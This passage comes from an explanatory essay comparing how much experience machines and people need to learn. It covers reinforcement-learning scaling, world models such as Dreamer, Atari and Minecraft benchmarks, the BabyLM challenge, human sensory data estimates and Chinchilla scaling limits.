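R<sub>0</sub> is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, about the value for the paper's preferred method in medium-sized runs, a model has made 90% of its eventual gain at three times C<sub>mid</sub> and 99% at ten times. Further practice on the same questions then adds almost nothing. The estimated ceiling for an 8-billion-parameter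 model learning mathematics was a success rate of 0.61.

In a run of 100,000 processor-hours, the curve from the first half gave a good forecast of the second half. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) later found that forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more for coding and planning. Most developers stop long before the curve flattens, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits their results as well as the curve does.

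The ceiling applies to a fixed model and set of questions. In the same experiments, a larger model beat the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute the smaller one had used. This fits the arithmetic of groups, since a more capable model starts with more questions that it sometimes gets right.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. Raising a score on AIME from 20% to 80% seems to take either 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning or letting the model write 100 times as much before answering. Such increases in reinforcement learning were practical while it used a tiny fraction of developers' compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total, but if it already uses as much as pretraining, the same increase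 multiplies the total by 5.5. The estimate rests on a few charts, some with no numbers on the compute axis, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also points out. It adds that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

### Why the model has to know something first

An untrained network almost never succeeds by chance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10<sup>50</sup>. Every attempt in every group would fail, so GRPO would never change the model.

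Pretraining raises that chance. After training on many solved problems, a model might solve a new one 2% of the time, about the minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. Patel argues that this is also why reinforcement learning often seems only to bring out abilities that a model already had. Millidge describes a stage between the two, called mid-training, in which developers continue next-token prediction on text resembling the target task. This stage supplies the many bits of information that the model needs to succeed occasionally, so reinforcement learning has to add only a few more to make it succeed reliably.

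Developers can also control the difficulty of the tasks. Khatri and colleagues stopped using questions that the model already solved at least 90% of the time, and this raised the highest performance the model could reach. Games between equally strong players automatically keep the chance of winning near one half, where each result is most informative. This helps explain why DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn chess from scratch, though it still needed tens of millions of games against itself.

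R1-Zero trained on roughly 208,000 questions and made about 26 attempts at each on average. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the usual number much higher, at hundreds to thousands of attempts per task.

### The cost of exploring an unfamiliar game

Pretraining on text helps a model much less in games of grids and symbols. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six kinds of puzzle, including a small Rubik's cube, a four-by-four Sudoku and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A 3-billion-parameter language model averaged 0.18 out of 1 before ordinary reinforcement learning and only 0.38 after it.

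The researchers blame how demanding exploration is for a language model. Such a game may have only four possible moves, but the model has to choose each token from more than 30,000, using billions of parameters each time. Their alternative, SCOUT, has a far smaller program do the early trial and error.

1. A tiny network with about 10,000 parameters learns each game by reinforcement learning on an ordinary processor.
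2. A program turns its best games into text.
3. The language model learns to predict the moves in that text.
4. The language model then practises the game itself, with reinforcement learning.

This raised the language model's average to 0.73 after step 3 and 0.86 after step 4. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training on the puzzles, scored 0.60. On a cube scrambled by three turns, the whole procedure used 9.6 hours of graphics-processor time, and the tiny network needed about ten minutes. Direct reinforcement learning used 24 hours and solved only 14% of cubes.

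The Sudoku results show how much reinforcement learning depends on the first few successes. The 3-billion-parameter model never solved a puzzle before training, and direct reinforcement learning brought it to 6%. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 8% of puzzles at the start and reached 74% by the same method. After imitating the tiny network, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 29%, and reinforcement learning then took it to 97%.

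SCOUT uses less compute for exploration, but not necessarily fewer attempts. Its tiny network still learns through extensive trial and error, which is practical because each move takes almost no compute. This wouldn't help with a task where each attempt is slow or expensive in the real world. The direct training also lasted only 200 steps, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap with SCOUT.

Language models also tend to choose their experiments badly. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a limited number of moves in three interactive tasks. The models settled too early on poor solutions and often did much worse than simple hand-written rules for exploring. Ordinary reinforcement learning may not fix this. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that agents trained only to complete tasks explored in narrow, repetitive ways. It proposes alternating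 normal training attempts with attempts rewarded for discovering more of the environment.

### Learning how the world responds

GRPO learns only from the score at the end of an attempt, although much more happens along the way. In *bits per sample*, Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting her second company. Very little of what she learned from her first came from knowing whether it succeeded or failed.

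A world model is a network that learns to predict what an environment will do after a given action, such as what the next screen of a game will look like. Its predictions are corrected at every step, even in a game the player loses, much as a language model's are in pretraining. The player can then try actions inside the world model without taking them in the real game. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning, while methods such as GRPO are model-free.

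*EfficientZero V2* (2024) uses a world model to plan each move.

1. A network compresses the screen into a list of numbers. Other networks predict how that list will change after each action, what reward will follow and how promising the new position is.
2. Before moving, the program samples several possible actions and simulates where they lead. It drops the less promising half and spends the remaining simulations on the others, until one action is left.
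3. It takes that action in the real game and stores the result.
4. During training, it returns to old positions and searches them again with its improved networks, so the same experience gives better lessons later.

The Dreamer series uses its world model mainly for practice. The program learns the model from real play, trains its player on long sequences simulated by the model, and then returns to the real game for more data. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), depended mostly on learning to predict its observations, whereas most earlier reinforcement learning methods had relied on rewards alone.

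### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of this approach is Atari 100k, which allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 old video games. Each action lasts four frames, so this comes to about two hours of play. Researchers convert the results into human-normalised scores:

(program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1, as *JEDI* (2026) explains. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the human player had a similar amount of time to become familiar with each game.

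EfficientZero V2 reached a mean normalised score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 in 2024, so it outscored the human player in about half the games or more. DreamerV3's mean was 1.25. However, a few games can raise the mean a lot. DreamerV3 scored 82 points in Boxing, where the usual human reference is about 12. This gives a normalised score of nearly 7, which accounts for about a fifth of its mean. In Amidar, a maze game, it scored 97 points against the human player's 1,720.

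More recent programs have the same weakness. In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* reported that its best program scored 1,205 points in the maze game Alien, where random play scores 185 and the human player 7,128, for a normalised score of 0.15. It reached 0.16 in Amidar. The other 2026 results have lower means than EfficientZero V2, though some have different aims. *Mixture-of-World Models* reached a mean of 1.10 with one model for all the games, while most methods train a new model for each. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean of 0.93 for its own method.

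On the Atari 100k benchmark, machines can learn some simple games from about two hours of play, starting with no knowledge of the games. They do worst in games where a player has to explore for a long time before earning any reward. In those games, a person can often guess from the pictures what to try.

### Minecraft diamonds without playing Minecraft

Finding a diamond in the game Minecraft is an example of a distant reward. A player must first gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, make better tools and dig deep underground. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes. In 2023, DreamerV3 became the first program to learn this from scratch, without human examples or a series of easier lessons. Every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play.

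Its successor, Dreamer 4, did so without any practice in the game. The system, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), has 2 billion parameters and learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play.

1. One part of the system learned to compress video frames, and another learned to predict the following frames from the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The system learned to imitate the recorded players and to predict when they would earn rewards, such as for collecting an item.
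3. It then practised by reinforcement learning inside the simulated game, where the world model supplied both the frames and the rewards.
4. The researchers put the finished player into the real game.

Dreamer 4 was the first program to obtain diamonds from recordings alone. It outperformed an earlier OpenAI system while using a hundredth of the data. It also did better than versions that only imitated people, so the simulated practice helped. The world model kept most of its ability to predict the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings included the players' actions. However, obtaining a diamond at all is easier than obtaining one reliably, and 2,500 hours is still a lot of experience.

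### Why language models still learn mostly from real attempts

World models reduce the need for real experience by using more compute. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports training times on a single gaming graphics card. To learn each Atari game from about two hours of play, DreamerV3 took 4 to 4.5 hours and DIAMOND, a more elaborate system, took 145 to 150. Dreamer 4 needed 256 to 1,024 of Google's specialised AI chips. Counting simulated practice as experience raises the same question as counting each rereading of a text.

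This exchange is often not worthwhile for language models. When a model is learning to program, a computer can run its code to get the exact result, usually with less computation than a large neural network would need to predict it. Mathematical answers also take little computation to check. Laboratories have concentrated on such tasks, so they have had little reason to replace the real environment with a learned one.

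World models would help more where real attempts are slow, such as negotiating with a client or running a month-long project. But they would be much harder to build there, because they would have to predict how people and organisations respond. They would also have to plan in larger units, since an action in Atari lasts a fifteenth of a second and nobody could plan a month's work by simulating it at that level of detail. By mid-2026, no laboratory had shown a world model that covered anything like the range of work that language models do.

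Techniques used with world models have also worked badly for language models. Atari programs learn well from old games stored in memory, but language models learn best from rollouts they have just produced. Millidge suggests that old rollouts give slightly wrong corrections, which hardly matter to a crude network but damage one that pretraining has finely tuned. Khatri and colleagues saw this sensitivity in one comparison, where more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 because it reduced tiny differences between the program that wrote the rollouts and the one that learned from them.

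## How much less experience do people need?

Estimates range from less than a hundredfold to more than a millionfold, depending on the skill and on whether a person's earlier life counts as training. The estimates for language are the most reliable, because researchers have recorded what children hear and some developers publish how much text they train their models on.

### Words heard and words read

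Between 2006 and 2009, 329 families in the Denver area had their young children carry a recorder in a front pocket for whole days. Software counted the adult words spoken near each child, which averaged about 12,700 in 12 hours. At that rate a child hears 4.6 million words a year, or about 56 million by age twelve. The oldest children had just turned four, so the figure for age twelve is an extrapolation. It also leaves out words from television, other children and reading.

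Other recordings give different rates. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* compares studies whose averages range from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour. Some of those recordings lasted only ten minutes, and a short visit may take place when a family is at its most talkative.

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough bounds on how many words a person hears and reads. A child who hears a lot of speech gets up to a million words a month, and if they go on to read two or three books a week, they could reach 400 million words by the age of twenty. A child whose caregivers say little around them may hear 100,000 words a month, which adds up to 6 million by five and roughly 30 million by twenty.

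*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists recent open models trained on between about 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3.1) and 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout). At three quarters of a word per token, that is 11 to 30 trillion words. The table shows those totals divided by four estimates of a person's experience.

| Person | Words met | Ratio at 15 trillion tokens | Ratio at 40 trillion tokens |
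|---|---|---|---|
| Keen reader aged 20, upper bound | 400 million | 28,000 | 75,000 |
| Twelve-year-old, common round figure | 100 million | 110,000 | 300,000 |
| Twelve-year-old at the Denver rate | 56 million | 200,000 | 540,000 |
| 20-year-old who heard little and doesn't read | 30 million | 375,000 | 1,000,000 |

Reasonable assumptions give ratios from roughly 10,000 to one million. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel calls the gap close to a millionfold, based on a person encountering about 200 million tokens by adulthood. That requires a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens. Using the published figures for open models and the same 200 million tokens for a person, the ratio is 75,000 to 200,000.

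Frank estimated a gap of only three to five orders of magnitude because the estimate compared people with GPT-3 and Chinchilla. Developers have since trained models on at least ten times as much text, which widened the gap by the same factor even though their learning algorithms hardly got worse.

The ratio also compares learners that end up with different abilities. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can answer questions about contract law and organic chemistry in several languages, which no twelve-year-old can do. A better comparison would be to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and test what it can do.

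### BabyLM

In BabyLM, a research competition first held in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the "strict" track, or 10 million in "strict-small". The organisers' software then tests the model. The larger limit is about as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. According to BabyLM, the language model Chinchilla was trained on well over 10,000 times as many.

Only part of the official text is what a child hears. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. The rest is mostly adult conversation. Entrants may substitute other text, and they may train on their text more than once. Since 2025 the organisers have limited entries to about ten passes because, according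 to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), a child could not plausibly hear everything hundreds of times. That limit still allows about a billion words of exposure from a 100-million-word text.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) find in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that the best entry so far is GPT-BERT, which won in 2024. It scored 86% after training on 100 million words and 81% after 10 million. A single person scores a little under 90%, and the pooled judgement of twenty people scores 96%. The version trained on 100 million words is therefore nearly level with a single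 person and ten points behind the group.

Two thirds of the words in GPT-BERT's training data came from educational web pages and synthetic text, and only about a tenth were speech to children. This difference from what a child hears may matter less than one would expect. Bazin and colleagues report that small models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia.

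Scores have not clearly risen since. For the 2025 round, the organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the ten-pass limit, and these versions beat the leading new entries in the 100-million-word track. In early May 2026, the best English BLiMP score on the new round's leaderboard was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), though entrants still had over two months to submit. In July, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reached 71% with 10 million words, about the same as the organisers' GPT-BERT baseline.

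The models do much worse on constructions that are rare in ordinary speech. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who had the rule "move the first 'is'" would say "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Models trained on 10 to 50 million words barely beat chance on tests of question formation, and going from 10 to 50 million didn't help. According to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite, children reach an adult-like level by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words.

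Models' knowledge of the world is weaker still. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest score at the time on the 100-million-word leaderboard for EWoK, a test of everyday physical and social knowledge. The score was 59.5%, and guessing gives about 50%. Models also don't learn words in the same order as children. One of the models in that paper showed no reliable correlation with children's order, and the official baseline showed a negative one.

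*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that GPT-BERT scored 81.5 on GLUE and SuperGLUE, a set of reading and inference tasks, when trained on 100 million words, and 76.5 when trained on 10 million. In both cases the model was then trained further on labelled examples of each task. For the 2025 round, the organisers considered replacing this further training with zero-shot prompting, where the model gets the question without worked examples, but concluded that models trained on so little text don't develop robust in-context learning. Earlier research suggests that the necessary circuitry forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than the 100-million-word track allows even with ten passes over the text. Frank points out that a child who has heard very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

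Researchers interpret these results differently. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), where the top model came within about 3% of people on BLiMP, argues that such scores reflect real grammatical generalisation. Wilcox et al. (2025), who organised the competition, add that the models don't reach these scores by means a child could plausibly use. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently human-level grammar still takes more text than a person encounters. These positions differ less than they seem to. For common constructions, 100 million words is nearly enough for an ordinary network, so a 100,000-fold gap poorly describes how much text it needs to learn basic grammar. Nobody can yet give a ratio for question formation, since more text within these limits made no difference.

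### Counting the senses

A child's words come with sights, sounds and things to touch, which word counts leave out. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated the visual part in slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard and used it to argue that a young child has taken in far more data than a language model. The appendix to *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reviews and revises his estimate.

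LeCun estimates how much visual data a child receives in the first four years. He multiplies 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 1,150 terabytes. Ten trillion tokens of text, at 2 bytes each, take up 20 terabytes, so the child receives about 57 times as much data.

The revision changes three of the numbers.

1. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas, scaled up to the human eye, suggest about 10 bits a second for each fibre, where LeCun had 10 bytes, or 80 bits.
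2. The two eyes see mostly the same things, so the second eye adds perhaps 20% and doesn't double the total. One million fibres × 10 bits × 1.2 gives 12 million bits a second.
3. The largest open text collections have grown to about 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes.

| | LeCun, age 4 | Revised, age 4 | Revised, age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual information per second | 160 million bits | 12 million bits | 12 million bits |
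| Waking seconds | 58 million | 58 million | 200 million |
| Visual total | 1,150 terabytes | 86 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Text | 20 terabytes | 80 terabytes | 80 terabytes |
| Child's total ÷ text | 57 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

On the revised figures, a four-year-old has seen about as much data as the model has read. In the essay's preferred comparison, a twelve-year-old has still taken in about 15 times as much as the model, because the essay also compresses the text to its estimated information content of 4 bits per token. The visual data is compressed only by the retina. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, such as the same kitchen every day, so compressing the visual data further would lower the ratio, perhaps below one.

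Counting in tokens reverses the comparison. Patel puts everything a person senses before adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, and even 400 billion would be only 1% of 40 trillion. This count treats thousands of bits from the optic nerve as one token, and nobody knows how many of those bits a child uses. Byrnes also objects that if a sighted child's visual data counts, the images used to train a model should count too, and the 80 terabytes include only text.

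### People born without sight or hearing

Patel and Byrnes both doubt that sensory data explains much, because people born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need sight. Byrnes says the same of deafblind people. He guesses, from memory, that vision supplies over 99% of the data reaching the brain. If so, a blind twelve-year-old has taken in at most about 3 terabytes, far less than the text used to train a large model. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also encounter fewer words than hearing people, since they can't follow a signed conversation without looking at it.

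On Byrnes's figures, a learner can lose nearly all visual data and still do well. This is strong evidence that the volume of such data is not the source of human ability.

It doesn't show that sensory experience is unimportant. A blind child still handles objects, walks into furniture, hears where voices come from and finds out what happens when a cup falls. Touch and movement may teach much of what sight teaches about space and cause, with far fewer bits. The 99% figure is also disputed. The essay's appendix includes a guess that the other senses together supply about as much information as vision, so a blind child would lose only half the total. Some people described as deafblind could also see and hear when they were younger, as Helen Keller could until the age of 19 months. Neither Patel nor Byrnes cites measurements of how such people learn. A proper test would compare how much experience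 they need for particular skills, as well as the level they eventually reach.

### Driving, games and robot arms

Outside language, the usual comparisons are much rougher. For driving, Patel assumes a teenager needs 20 hours of practice and Byrnes assumes 30, but neither cites a source. If the teenager averages 30 miles an hour, that is 600 to 900 miles. According to *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

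Dividing one by the other gives a ratio between 220,000 and 17 million. But a car has to be able to drive before it can log autonomous miles, so these totals measure how far the systems have driven, not how much driving they needed in order to learn. They also include long stretches of empty road that may not have improved the software.

Patel says that counting all sixteen years of the teenager's life still leaves a gap of at least three or four orders of magnitude. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times as much, which fits the claim. Waymo's road miles come to 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times as much, and adding two billion simulated miles would raise that to less than 800 times. But most of the teenager's hours had little to do with driving, so the gap in relevant experience is larger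 than these ratios.

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build and command armies in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached its top league, Grandmaster, after imitating 971,000 human games and then playing against versions of itself. At ten minutes a game, the human games last about 18 years. The amount of self-play is an estimate by the essay's author, worked out from details in DeepMind's paper. Twelve training set-ups each took in about 25,000 new steps a second for 44 days, and each step covered about 0.369 seconds of play:

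12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or about 13,300 years.

The essay says that a person can become competitive in well under a year of play, but a competitive player is usually some way below Grandmaster. The 13,300 years are also the total for a league of programs that learned by playing one another. Divided equally, that is about 1,100 years for each set-up.

Byrnes says AlphaZero played 40 million games of chess against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for twenty years would play 73,000, about 1/550 of that. AlphaZero ended up far stronger than any person, so it must have passed good amateurs well before game 40 million. The human total also leaves out all the positions a player works through in thought. Byrnes accepts that a program with a learned model of the rules might need only a hundred real games and could practise the rest "in its head",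 but still considers the 40 million important. Byrnes adds that in people, imagined play replaces fresh experience rather than adding to it.

The numbers for robot arms are the vaguest. Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves. That suggests a ratio above 100,000, with no known upper limit because the robots still can't do the work. But the person is learning only a new set of controls. They already know how to pick up a mug without spilling it from years of using their hands, and the robot has to learn that as well.

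### Which comparisons are like for like?

| Skill | Person | Machine | Ratio | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 30 to 400 million words by adulthood | 11 to 30 trillion words | 28,000 to 1 million | Model learns far more facts; senses left out |
| Driving, practice only | 20 to 30 hours | 200 million to 10 billion miles | 220,000 to 17 million | Person's childhood left out; miles driven are not miles needed |
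| Driving, whole life | 93,000 waking hours | 6.7 to 330 million hours | 70 to 3,600 | Most of the person's hours are irrelevant |
| StarCraft II | Under a year of play | 13,300 years, or 1,100 per set-up | Over 1,000 | Levels of skill differ |
| Chess | 73,000 games (assumed) | 40 million games | About 550 | AlphaZero is much stronger |
| Operating a robot arm | Hours | Millions of hours | Over 100,000 | Person already has skilled hands |

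The language comparison is the fairest of these because both totals count from the start of learning, when the child is a newborn and the network's weights are random. BabyLM improves on it by training the network on about as many words as a child hears, though the child also has senses and whatever evolution supplies at birth. Counting a driver's whole life is fair for the same reason, but an hour in a classroom is hardly equivalent to one spent driving.

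The other rows compare a person who has general experience with a network that starts with little or none. AlphaZero had no experience of any kind before its first game, while a beginner at chess already understands turns, opponents and what it means to lose. These ratios therefore can't show how quickly a machine with broad prior training would learn. Measuring that would require a person and a machine that both have some background, and a task that is new to both.

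## Why do people need less experience?

Someone learning a new skill brings prior knowledge, inborn drives and learning mechanisms, a very large brain and good ways of practising. All of these probably help people learn from less experience than machines need. People disagree mainly about how much each one contributes, and researchers have measured some far better than others.

### What players already know

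People who see a key, a door and some spikes in an unfamiliar video game can guess what to do. To measure how much such guesses help, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door, then made disguised versions of it. Most of the disguises changed only the pictures, not the rules. A separate group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

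| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for dangerous things | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
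| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| No useful visual cues about objects | 20 minutes | 40 |

Players saved time by knowing what particular objects do, but they saved more by relying on general assumptions. Players did worst when they could no longer assume that distinct-looking things are worth investigating, or that things that look alike behave alike. Infants also acquire general assumptions earlier. They expect objects to move as connected wholes by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months.

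The disguises should not affect a learner with no such knowledge. The researchers tested this with a reinforcement learning program, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. The program needed about 4 million actions, and most of the disguises made no significant difference. The only one that slowed it was making similar things look different, which nearly doubled the number of actions. The program used a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over the screen, so its designers had already built in an assumption about similarity.

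These cues leave much of the gap in the small game unexplained. People needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures, and 6,500 with pictures that hid what things were and where the player could stand. That made them about 1,300 times as efficient as the program with the normal pictures and about 600 times as efficient with the altered ones. Even an elevenfold slowdown, as in the last row of the table, would leave people more than 100 times as efficient.

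Other priors may account for the rest. In the hardest version they were given, players still expected things to fall and the left arrow to move them left, and they knew that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The 20-minute average is probably too low, because many players gave up before the end. Nobody knows how slowly a person with no relevant priors would learn.

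Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people headed straight for a princess, and reaching her ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

### Giving a machine the right assumptions

If priors explain the gap, a machine with those priors should learn about as fast as a person. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a program called EMPA. EMPA starts by assuming that the world consists of objects, that some objects pursue goals, and that contact between the same two kinds of object always has the same effect.

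1. EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and any collisions.
2. It considers possible rulebooks for the game, written in a simple language for describing video games. It ranks them by Bayesian inference, so a rulebook becomes more probable the better it predicts what has happened so far.
3. It plans how to bring together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch, since those collisions reveal most about the rules.
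4. It simulates possible moves with the most probable rulebook and breaks the goal into smaller ones, such as getting closer to a key.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people across 90 simple games. They measured efficiency as the share of levels completed times the number of levels completed per action. On 79 of the games, EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people. DDQN, a widely used reinforcement learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 actions. DDQN needed 250,000 actions to finish the first two levels and had not finished the others after a million.

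EMPA learns quickly partly because it has little to find out. Its language can describe about 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> games with ten kinds of object. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 125, so 125 perfectly chosen yes-or-no observations would pick out the right game.

But the games come from the same language, so the theories EMPA could consider closely matched the worlds it had to learn. It was also given the objects, so it didn't have to learn to see. Chollet's formula divides by priors, so under it EMPA's designers would deserve much of the credit for its skill. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in a world that fits the assumptions less well. Their experiment shows that good priors are enough to learn simple games about as fast as people do, but a network might also acquire such priors from data.

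### What can evolution supply?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model. He is replying to people who think language models need so much text to make up for what evolution gave humans. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which takes two bits to record because it has four possibilities. The whole genome holds at most 750 megabytes, a quarter of the 3 gigabytes that Patel allows, and only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. The largest language models take up terabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so even a genome that described nothing else would have about one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

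Genes therefore can't store the strengths of individual connections, which are the nearest thing in the brain to a model's parameters. This is a good argument against the idea that training on trillions of tokens only brings a model to the point where a newborn starts. It doesn't rule out innate priors, because a short rule can affect a large network. A programmer can specify the similarity assumption in a convolutional network in a few lines, however many parameters the network has. The genome has plenty of room for such rules, and for settings such as how fast each part of the brain learns.

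Patel thinks that evolution found good settings and loss functions, and that people do the equivalent of training parameters during their lives. The researcher Adam Marblestone developed a version of this idea in an interview with Patel. Pretraining uses essentially one loss function, but Marblestone suggests that the brain may have many, for different areas and stages of development, which together produce a curriculum for what each area needs to learn. For example, an early signal that rewarded infants for looking at faces would give them plenty of practice with faces before they needed to read expressions.

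Experiments with curiosity show that a simple reward signal can reduce how much experience a program needs. Dubey and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning program that earned a reward only for finishing the small game, and after 10 million actions it was nowhere near succeeding. The program that succeeded in about 4 million actions also earned rewards for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict, but it still needed more than a thousand times as many actions as a person. Marblestone's larger set of signals remains a hypothesis.

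The rule by which the brain changes its connections is a weaker explanation. It almost certainly differs from the calculus-based method used for neural networks, but the LessWrong essay on the sample efficiency gap argues that it is probably no better. The brain has to learn from noisy, local signals, while a computer can calculate a precise correction for every parameter. Learning rules modelled on biology have not matched the standard method on large networks.

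### How much data could a bigger brain save?

Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Patel puts a leading model at around 5 trillion parameters, and the brain has 100 trillion synapses. If we very roughly count one synapse as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times larger. The Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>, gives an upper limit on how much size alone could reduce the number of tokens needed.

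1. Start with a model that has the best split of compute between its N parameters and D tokens. At that split α·A/N<sup>α</sup> equals β·B/D<sup>β</sup>, so the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty.
2. The two penalties together are therefore (1 + β/α) · B/D<sup>β</sup>.
3. Make the model infinitely large. The size penalty falls to zero, so the model can reach the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, D′, for which B/D′<sup>β</sup> = (1 + β/α) · B/D<sup>β</sup>.
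4. Cancel B and rearrange. The saving in data is D/D′ = (1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>.

Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An infinitely large model would reduce the data needed for the same loss about 8.5-fold with the original Chinchilla constants and 7-fold with the corrected ones. A model 20 times larger, like the brain in Patel's comparison, would reduce it only about fourfold. With the corrected constants, the infinitely large model would still need about 190 billion tokens, nearly a thousand times the 200 million that Patel estimates for a person.

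Patel gives the limit as about tenfold and says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. Sufficiently different constants would, because the limit would be 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousandfold, if both exponents were 0.1. The exponents that researchers have measured are well above 0.1.

The derivation also assumes that the two penalties simply add up. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 training runs from a collection called Farseer and 134 of their own at Meta. Like the researchers behind SoftQ, they found that extra data helped large models more than small ones, so they raised the sum of the penalties to a power k:

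L = E + (A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>)<sup>k</sup>

The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45, where 1 would mean simple addition. The new formula reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for three large runs at Meta that the fit had not included.

But a more accurate formula doesn't make size a better explanation. Two models with the same value inside the brackets have the same loss for any k, so the derivation gives the same expression with different exponents. The table applies that expression to each published fit.

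| Training runs | Formula | α | β | Limit on the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | Simple addition | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5-fold |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | Simple addition | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1-fold |
| Farseer | Simple addition | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14-fold |
| Farseer | With k | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7-fold |
| Meta | Simple addition | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1-fold |
| Meta | With k | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7-fold |

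These limits apply only to a model that starts from the best split. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 is much smaller than that split would make it. An infinitely large model could match its predicted loss with about 90 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, a reduction of more than 160-fold.

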